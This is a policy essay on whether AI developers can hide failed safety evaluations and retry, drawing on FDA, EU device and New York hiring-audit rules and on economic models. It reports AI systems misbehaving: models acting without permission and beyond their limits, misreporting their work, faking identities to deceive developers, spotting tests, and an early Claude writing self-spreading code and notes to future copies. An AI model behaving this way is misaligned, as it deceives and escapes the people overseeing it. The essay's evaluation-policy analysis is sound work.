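Suppose an AI agent fails a test because it deletes a user's files without asking. The developer finds that training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and never penalised it for exceeding its instructions. If the developer changes the rewards, and the agent now asks before any step the user might object to, that is a repair. If the developer only trains the agent to ask before deleting files, that is a narrow fix, because the agent may still cancel a booking or share a document without permission. A new layout for the agent's replies would be an immaterial change, and resubmitting the agent would only give the same model another chance to pass by luck.

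To tell a repair from a narrow fix or an immaterial change, evaluators need evidence from the changed model.

| Evidence | Repair | Narrow fix | Immaterial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Passes | Passes | May pass by luck |
| New test items for the same fault | Passes | Often fails | Fails about as often as before |
| Related risks | Usually improve | Change little | Don't change |
| Account of what the developer changed | Explains the failure and how the change removes its cause | Explains only why the tested behaviour stopped | Has no clear connection to the failure |

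More runs of the original test can rule out a lucky pass, but they can't expose a fix that works only on the original items. To detect that, the evaluator needs new items as well as the old ones. OpenAI did something similar with its own tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company retested the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks to check that the improvement was real.

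A model can improve much more on the test its developer targeted than on related risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public release, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also reported that in a broader simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

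Astra did worse when UK AISI tested it in simulated attacks on the software supply chain. It carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer. Among other things, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the tests put the model in different situations, and Astra often seemed aware that UK AISI's test was a simulation. But a reader who had seen only the fall from 48% to zero would have thought that OpenAI had solved the problem generally, when it had done so in only one setting.

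An account of the change helps an evaluator decide which new tests to run. If the developer says it removed a general tendency to overstep, the evaluator can look for that tendency in tasks the developer didn't mention. It also matters whether the developer wrote its tests before or after training the model, because it may have trained the model with existing tests in mind. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

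Fixing one fault in a model can also cause others, and an evaluator who repeats only the failed test may miss them. For instance, a model that learns to ask permission more often might become easier to talk into harmful tasks. A materially changed model therefore needs a full evaluation, even if that takes its developer longer than a retest.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI recently acted on a failure by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

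Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the Associated Press story, which Japan Today published as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, gives neither the model's scores nor the score it needed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the standard or fell far short.

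On 26 October, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series. A list of recent cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The shared version number doesn't show that Terra was a repaired version of the shelved model.

News reports also differed on whether OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra or only postponed it. Japan Today called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release the model. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. If it kept to that plan, GPT-6.2 Astra is in part a changed version of the model that failed. The effect of a cap on attempts per model would then depend on whether the two count as one model. The same question arises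 in legal definitions of a substantial modification.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. The card's main findings, as relayed by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released, rather than with GPT-6.1. That comparison would help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how far OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

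On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tests of longer agentic tasks. Since GPT-6.1 had done worse than GPT-6 Astra, this suggests that OpenAI reversed much of the decline, assuming it used similar tests. However, GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to the dishonesty that had helped stop GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2, but the main findings don't include a measure that would allow the two models to be compared on this.

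GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests are becoming more misleading. He may be right, though we can't tell from this greater awareness how much better the model behaved because of it. In a later post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "mission creep" was common in the new model. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but it concerns the same tendency to overstep that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1.

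UK AISI examined GPT-6.2 in addition to OpenAI's own tests and found misaligned behaviour, as Mowshowitz notes. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra, so it was well placed to compare the two released models. But GPT-6.1 failed OpenAI's internal tests, and the reports of that failure don't mention an outside evaluator, so GPT-6.2 is not a known case of a developer returning to an outside evaluator that had rejected its model.

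The GPT-6.1 case isn't good evidence of shopping either. OpenAI gave up a planned release the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that wanted only a favourable result could have released GPT-6.1 as planned. Jackson objects that a private company shouldn't make this decision at all, because it has strong financial reasons to release its best model and its competitors may be less careful. The case supports part of that objection. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6.1 had failed and that GPT-6.2 was good enough, and without a published pass mark nobody outside the company can check that it applied the same standard to both.

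### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which advised against releasing it either publicly or within the company. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

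Anthropic itself disclosed this advice in the system card it published with the final model in May 2025. It said its own tests had found similar problems in the early version, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic said it had largely fixed this with further training.

That explanation identifies a general cause, so an evaluator could have tested it. If excessive obedience caused the deception, the final model should have deceived less in Apollo's original scenarios and in new ones built around other harmful instructions. But the system card reported Apollo's results only for the early version, and relied on Anthropic's own tests to show that the final version was better. The repair may well have fixed the cause, but readers had no independent evidence that it did.

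The case also supports allowing early attempts to fail. Apollo found the problem while Anthropic could still change the model, and Anthropic might have been less willing to share an early version if its failure had counted against the final one. Asking Apollo to test the final version as well would have preserved the benefit of early testing and provided better evidence that the problem was fixed.

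The public learned of GPT-6.1's failure from a newspaper report and of the early Claude's from the developer's own document. Jain gave the newspaper an interview, so OpenAI cooperated with the report, but it isn't clear whether the company would have announced the failure otherwise. We can't estimate from these two cases how often failures stay hidden, because a search for examples finds only the ones that became public.

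## Who learns of a failure, and what outsiders can infer

A confidential rejection can still count against a later pass, depending on who knows about it. The next evaluator can test for the same fault again if they know about the failure. A regulator that keeps a record of every attempt can see how many the developer needed to pass.

| Who might learn of the failure | What they can do if they know | What happens if they don't |
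|---|---|---|
| The public, including customers and investors | Give a later pass less weight, or avoid the product | They overrate the pass |
| The next evaluator | Look for the same fault and ask what the developer changed | The developer gets a fresh start by switching |
| A regulator that keeps records | Count the attempts, compare the results and enforce a limit | Nobody can say how many attempts there were |

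The rules for medicines, medical devices and hiring software each inform a different mix of these people.

### Medicines: one judge with a complete file

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter describing the deficiencies, as FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains. The company can correct them and resubmit. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* used the agency's letters to follow 302 applications for new drugs. Of these, 151 failed at the first submission, and 71 of those later won approval.

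For a long time the FDA kept its rejection letters confidential, at least until it approved the drug. Companies could reapply repeatedly, but they had little room to shop for evaluations because no other body could approve the drug for the US market. The FDA also had its earlier letter on file, so its reviewers could check whether the new evidence answered the old objections.

The secrecy left the public badly informed. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers worked at the FDA, so they could read the letters. They split each letter into separate statements and looked for matching ones in the company's press releases. They found matches for 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%, according to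 RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*.

Companies issued no press release about 18% of the FDA rejection letters. Seven letters cited high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned this, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge*. Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* reported that for about a fifth of the letters, the company issued a release that had nothing in common with the letter. Companies mentioned the request in a release for 59% of the 32 letters that asked for a new trial.

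So most companies admitted the rejection but left out most of the reasons, perhaps because investors often already knew that a company had applied. In a later study, described in CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*, companies publicly disclosed 222 of 249 applications for new drugs and biological medicines. An investor who knows about an application, and roughly how long a review takes, will notice if no approval follows, but has no way of noticing that a press release leaves out most of the agency's objections.

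Companies were much less open about refuse-to-file letters, in which the FDA declines to begin a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. The sample included applications for new uses of existing drugs, which may attract less attention from investors, so the comparison isn't strictly like for like.

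The FDA began publishing its letters in bulk in July 2025. The first batch of more than 200 concerned drugs that it had eventually approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of these letters were already public. On 4 September the FDA added 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. The letters name the company but omit trade secrets. Wicks and Butler (2025) wrote in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never before had access to letters about drugs that were still under review or that the agency never approved.

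Publishing rejection letters lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the company. If the FDA asks for a new trial and later approves the drug without one, a reader who has both the rejection letter and the approval can ask why. When the letters were secret, the public had to trust that the agency had good reasons. An AI regulator that kept failures confidential would need the same trust. It could prevent shopping only if developers had to use it and couldn't rely on a pass from another evaluator.

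A record of formal refusals can also miss many failures. Health Canada, Canada's drug regulator, considered 272 new active substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. Companies withdrew 14 submissions, 11 of them after the regulator had found deficiencies that would have ruled out approval. A company that expects to fail can withdraw before the regulator decides, just as a company can dismiss its auditor before the auditor issues an opinion.

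### European product law: telling the next evaluator

A manufacturer usually needs a certificate from a notified body to sell a medical device in the European Union, unless the device is in the lowest risk class. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have designated to check products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which creates an opportunity for shopping. This arrangement is closer than FDA review to the way AI developers use outside evaluators.

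Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) restricts that opportunity in three ways:

- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment.
- If a manufacturer withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must inform the other notified bodies through a shared electronic system.
- A manufacturer that applies to a new body must declare any such withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal.

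Suppose a notified body tells the maker of an insulin pump that the pump's software has a serious fault. The maker withdraws its application and goes to a notified body in another country. The new body will know about the earlier application, and Article 53 lets it demand whatever information it needs for a proper assessment. If the maker has repaired the software, it can still get its certificate. The rule doesn't limit how often a manufacturer can apply, so an honest company loses little.

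The EU's AI Act (2024) has similar rules in Article 45 and Annex VII. The table compares them with the rules for medical devices.

| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to two bodies at once | Forbidden | The provider must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another body |
| After a refusal | The manufacturer must tell the next body | The body that refused must tell the other notified bodies and the national authority that oversees it |
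| After a withdrawal before the decision | The body must tell the others, and the manufacturer must tell the next one | No express rule |
| Access for the public | Refused certificates go into a public database | Notified bodies must protect the confidentiality of what they learn |

The AI Act requires the notified body to report a refusal, and the notified body has less reason than the provider to hide one. But the Act doesn't cover withdrawn applications, which leaves a gap in reporting. The written declaration may partly close that gap, because a provider that had already lodged the same application elsewhere couldn't truthfully sign it. A provider that had slightly changed its system, though, might argue that the new application was different.

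Annex VII also requires the provider to retrain a system before applying again in one situation, when the system fails because of the data used to train it. The notified body's refusal must then explain what was wrong with the data.

These rules apply to very few AI systems. Under the AI Act's own procedure, notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces or emotions, and a provider of such a system can choose to assess itself if it fully follows the official technical standards. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including software for hiring or marking exams, assess themselves whether or not they follow those standards. AI in a medical device goes through the device procedure, so Article 53 applies to it. General-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate obligations and don't need a certificate from a notified body. A frontier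 developer that moved from one evaluator to another would therefore not trigger the duty to report refusals.

### New York: the employer decides what to publish

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent audit every year and post a summary on their websites. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

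In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software, but couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software is outside the law because it doesn't "substantially assist" decisions, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

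Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few, because auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

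Employers had a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The interviews make it likely that selective publication explains at least part of the pattern. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the employers with the fairest software may also have been the most willing to commission an audit.

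*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the companion study, drew on interviews with 17 people who worked with the law. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave "stellar results", though auditors said they would never do so. Another described clients who supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the early results showed a problem. The additional data may well have made the audits more accurate, but if clients add data only when they dislike the result, the corrections will mostly go in their favour.

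Groves and colleagues recommended that a regulator keep all the audits in one place. New York had no such public collection, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours assembling one for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Some employers and auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

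The city's enforcement agency did little better than outsiders. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

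The law thus gave the public a right to see each audit, but nobody received a list of the audits that existed. Before 2025, the FDA had a complete record that the public could not see, and it was in a far better position to notice a repeated attempt. A complete record in one office seems more useful for preventing shopping than a publication rule that companies apply to themselves.

### When silence is bad news

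In economic theory, outsiders can often infer bad news when an employer publishes nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers should normally assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can publish it for free, but can't lie about it. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model has the average score of 60. The developers with 80 and 100 therefore gain by publishing. The average of the other three is now 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can work out its score.

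This reasoning works only if customers know that each developer has a score. Job applicants in New York don't know whether an employer has an audit. If 70 of 100 silent employers use no hiring software and 30 are hiding a bad audit, the chance that any given one is hiding a bad audit is only 30%. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that when outsiders can't tell whether someone has news, people with bad news can stay silent and pass for people with no news.

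A developer that has shopped for a pass is even harder to catch than one that stays silent, because it publishes a genuine pass and leaves out the failures. Customers could still infer the truth if developers could prove how many attempts they had made. Those that passed first time would prove it, and customers would become suspicious of the rest. Developers with one failure would then prove they had only one, and so on until everyone had disclosed. But a developer has no document proving that it made no other attempts, even if it publishes the report of every failure. Customers therefore can't tell a developer that passed first time from one with nine hidden failures.

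A single evaluator can't prove that a developer passed on its first attempt either, since it knows only about the attempts it handled. A regulator or a shared register could, if every evaluator reported to it. Without publishing any failures, it could confirm a first-attempt pass when the developer asked. Developers with good records would ask, and customers could be suspicious of the others. A confidential register might therefore lead to much voluntary disclosure.

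### Why certifiers hide rejections

Evaluators could also publish their own rejections, but they have good commercial reasons not to. *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies this choice with a model of sellers who need a certificate. Its main example is academic publishing, where journals don't list the papers they reject, so an author can start with the most prestigious journal and work down.

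The model makes these assumptions:

- A product's quality is high, low or unacceptable. At first neither the seller nor the buyers know which.
- A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, and a lenient one also passes low-quality products. Neither ever makes a mistake.
- A seller can apply to only one certifier at a time, so a rejection delays the sale.
- Buyers sometimes notice the delay and realise that the strict certifier rejected the product.
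- Buyers understand how sellers behave and adjust what they will pay.

Let ρ be the chance that an acceptable product is of high quality, and let r be the chance that buyers assign to high quality when they see a lenient certificate. S(r) is what the seller then earns. After a delay the seller keeps only a fraction δ of the earnings, and buyers notice the delay with probability d. In the simple case where earnings depend only on what buyers believe, a seller with an acceptable product who tries the strict certifier first expects:

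W₁ = ρS(1) + (1 − ρ)δ[dS(0) + (1 − d)S(r)]

A seller who goes straight to the lenient certifier expects:

W₂ = S(r)

Suppose high-quality products are worth 100, low-quality ones are worth 40, and the two are equally common. A delay costs 10% of the earnings, and buyers notice 20% of delays. If every seller went straight to the lenient certifier, buyers would pay the average value of 70. But any one seller could expect 78.8 by trying the strict certifier first, so they all do. Buyers then realise that every product with a lenient certificate has failed the strict test, and pay only 40 for such products. Sellers now expect 68, less than the 70 they would earn if nobody tried the strict certifier. Still, no seller wants to go straight to the lenient one, because that would bring in only 40.

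When rejections are disclosed, all sellers now go straight to the lenient certifier. A seller who does this can show that it has no rejections and earn 70. A seller who tries the strict certifier first still expects to earn 68, because everyone learns of a rejection.

| | Rejections hidden | Rejections disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Where sellers apply first | The strict certifier | The lenient certifier |
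| What a seller expects to earn | 68 | 70 |
| What buyers learn | Whether each product is of high or low quality | Only that each product is acceptable |

In this model, mandatory disclosure never makes sellers worse off and sometimes helps them, but it may leave buyers with less information. In an extension where quality depends on the seller's effort, disclosure can also lower quality, because a seller that avoids the strict test has less reason to make that effort. Similarly, AI developers might avoid the toughest evaluators if their failures were made public.

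Delay and leaks can discourage sellers from trying the strict certifier even without a disclosure rule. In the example, sellers would go straight to the lenient certifier if a delay cost at least 38% of their earnings, or if buyers noticed at least 85% of delays. Occasional leaks to journalists would fall well short of that rate.

Farhi and colleagues found that strict certifiers always prefer to hide rejections, because disclosing them would drive clients away. The certifiers also would not agree among themselves to disclose them. This holds even if they charge no fees and only want as many applicants as possible. The pressure to hide rejections comes from the seller choosing the certifier, so an AI evaluator that charges developers nothing can face it too.

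Farhi and colleagues also describe a test provider that became less open. American colleges used to receive all of an applicant's scores on the SAT, an entrance exam. In 2009, the exam's owner began letting students choose which scores to report, as its competitor, the ACT, had long done. The head of admissions at Stanford University asked whether the owner made the change to benefit students or because it feared losing market share.

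AI customers have more reason to worry about hidden failures than the buyers in the model do. Those buyers aren't fooled, because they know which certifier is stricter and can guess where a product went first. AI evaluators have no agreed ranking, so a customer who sees a pass from one of them can't infer that another has refused. The model's certifiers also make no mistakes, so a second attempt with the same certifier would be pointless. The model therefore covers shopping for a lower standard, but not retrying in the hope of a lucky result. Farhi and colleagues acknowledge that the case for disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive.

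A seller who wants to avoid the stigma of a lenient certificate can pay for an exact grade that shows the product's true quality. The model predicts that exact grades will displace pass-or-fail certificates if grading is cheap enough, unless sellers gain by keeping buyers uncertain. Similarly, if an AI evaluator published how far an AI model scored above the threshold, a developer would find it harder to conceal that the model was weak, though it could still search for a lucky grade.

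### When attempts are costly

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model a persuader who wants a decision-maker to approve a project, whether or not it is good. The persuader can run repeated tests in search of a lucky result, each at a cost. Each result is informative but sometimes wrong. The decision-maker sees only the favourable results that the persuader chooses to show, and doesn't know how many tests were run.

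If the tests are accurate enough, a sufficient number of favourable results will still convince a decision-maker who knows that the unfavourable ones are hidden. Favourable results are harder to get for a bad project, so each one costs more on average. The person running the tests also learns from the failures and may decide that continuing isn't worth the money.

The earlier example shows how this could work for AI. Half the models are unsafe, and unsafe models pass 5% of attempts while safe ones pass 90%. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether its model is safe. It estimates a 47.5% chance of passing on its first attempt. After one failure it lowers its estimate to 13.1%, and after two to 5.9%. It stops when an attempt costs more than this chance multiplied by the value of a pass.

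| Cost of an attempt, as a share of the value of a pass | When the developer gives up | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | After one failure | 5.3% |
| 10% | After two failures | 9.0% |
| 5.5% | After three failures | 12.5% |
| Less than 5% | Never | 50% |

A customer who knew these costs could judge the pass fairly well without seeing any failures. At a cost of 10%, hidden failures make little difference, because a developer that weighs the costs would hide at most one before a pass. Below 5%, the customer can infer nothing from the pass, because the expected gain from another attempt always exceeds its cost.

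The value of a pass matters as much as the cost of an attempt. Felgenhauer and Schulte found that people who can show only a limited number of results fail to persuade a decision-maker when they have too much to gain. The decision-maker knows they would have kept testing until they had enough good results.

Requiring more than one pass can restore some of the deterrent. Suppose each attempt costs 4% of the value of approval, and a developer knows its model is unsafe. If it would need 20 attempts on average to get one pass, the total cost would be 80% of that value, so shopping is profitable. Getting two passes would take 40 attempts on average and cost 160%, more than approval is worth. A safe model would need just over two attempts to get both passes, at a cost of about 9%. This works only if the attempts are independent, because a model that passes once because of a gap in the test will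 pass again for the same reason.

Customers rarely know what an AI evaluation costs the developer, which varies greatly between a quick automated test and an embedded assessment. A developer that can obtain the questions or write similar ones can also test many versions of its model privately for little more than the price of the computing, and pay for an official attempt only when it expects to pass.

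## What current and proposed rules for frontier models allow

Whether a frontier developer can hide a failure and try again depends on which rules apply, and several sets of rules now overlap. Developers arrange some tests themselves. The US government also reviews models before release, the European Union has a code of practice, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Three major bills were still pending in Congress in early December 2026.

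The answers to five questions show how much room each set of rules leaves for evaluation shopping. The table's last row describes the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, as introduced in July 2026.

| | Who chooses the evaluator? | Can the developer replace it? | Who sees a failure? | Is there a limit on further attempts? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary private testing** | The developer | Yes | Whoever the contract allows | No | Whatever the contract and the developer allow |
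| **CAISI's testing agreements** | Nobody, since CAISI does the testing | No | CAISI and the developer | Depends on the agreement | Very little, since CAISI has stopped publishing its research |
| **The US government's review framework** | The government | Secret | Secret | Secret | A partial release of records after a lawsuit |
| **EU code of practice** | The developer | No rule against it | The EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows | No | Sometimes a summary |
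| **California's SB 53** | The developer, if it uses one | No rule against it | Depends on what the developer includes in its summary | No | A summary of risk assessments and their results |
| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The text is silent | The regulator at once, the public within 30 days | No | A summary and a redacted report |

Only voluntary private testing clearly allows both confidential rejection and unlimited reapplication. The FRONTIER Act would stop developers from hiding a finished report but not from trying again. The European and Californian rules could allow both, depending on contracts and on how developers describe their own tests. A failure in one of the government's reviews can stay hidden from the public, but the reviewer will know about it.

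### Voluntary testing and the December deadline

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models, but the statement fairly describes private evaluation.

Developers have begun to give up some control over publication. Anthropic, for example, kept only a narrow right to redact METR's findings. But these terms are set between one developer and one evaluator, so a developer that dislikes them can ask for different ones in its next contract or hire another evaluator.

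Under an accord with the White House in September 2026, six frontier developers agreed to hire outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the White House's SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December. Developers can therefore no longer go without an auditor, which was their easiest way to avoid bad news. However, a company that hires its own auditor normally also chooses it. Whether the accord reduces shopping will depend on what happens when a developer dismisses an auditor, and on whether anyone else learns what that auditor found.

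### Europe and the states

Rules for frontier models in Europe and US states mostly concern safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will assess and reduce severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement these frameworks. A framework describes how a developer intends to test its models, but not how many tests a model failed.

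The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't find one.

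The developer picks the evaluator but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. It must also pass on any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a bioweapon, the developer could hire a second evaluator, who might find nothing. If the first contract was confidential, the developer might argue that it can send the AI Office only the second report. If the developer ended the first evaluation early, there may be no report to send. The AI Act's duty to tell other evaluators about a refusal wouldn't apply here, because it covers only notified bodies.

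California's SB 53 (2025) doesn't require outside evaluation. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under that framework, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer writes the framework, so it has some freedom to decide which tests belong in the summary. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published one pass and left out four failures might break that rule, though a court would first have to learn about the failures.

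New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious safety incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two as closely related laws.

### The dispute over the government's secret framework

In May 2026, CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer that does badly in its tests can therefore expect only the government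 to know, unless the developer or a journalist reveals the result.

The administration also has an unpublished framework, connected with Executive Order 14409, for deciding which frontier models companies can release. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what was in it. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, and the government released 132 pages. Even then, Marcus described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

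The secrecy matters more because the review seems to be compulsory in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, a framework that outsiders can't read determines whether a developer may resubmit a model, how soon, and whether reviewers consider its earlier failures.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. A developer that knew the test prompts could train its model to pass, and a detailed account of a failure could show attackers which safeguards to target. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and may share less with a reviewer who publishes everything. The FRONTIER Act covers most of these reasons by letting developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security if published.

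These reasons justify hiding a test's contents much better than hiding its procedure. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a developer may resubmit a model twice, or that a model failed once before it passed. Without a published procedure, outsiders can only take the results on faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique of the executive order, argues that the country must not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith".

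Secrecy can also hurt developers. During the summer, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticised the controls as ad hoc and lacking due process. A developer that doesn't know what standard its model failed can't easily fix it, and may have to keep submitting new versions until the government accepts one. A developer trying to fix a problem may therefore behave the same way as one shopping for a pass.

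### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that also included a voluntary federal testing programme. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the new bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

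The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The IVO would check whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

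The developer chooses its IVO but can't keep a bad report to itself. The bill sets this timetable:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has changed or will change in response.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those changes are adequate.
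4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

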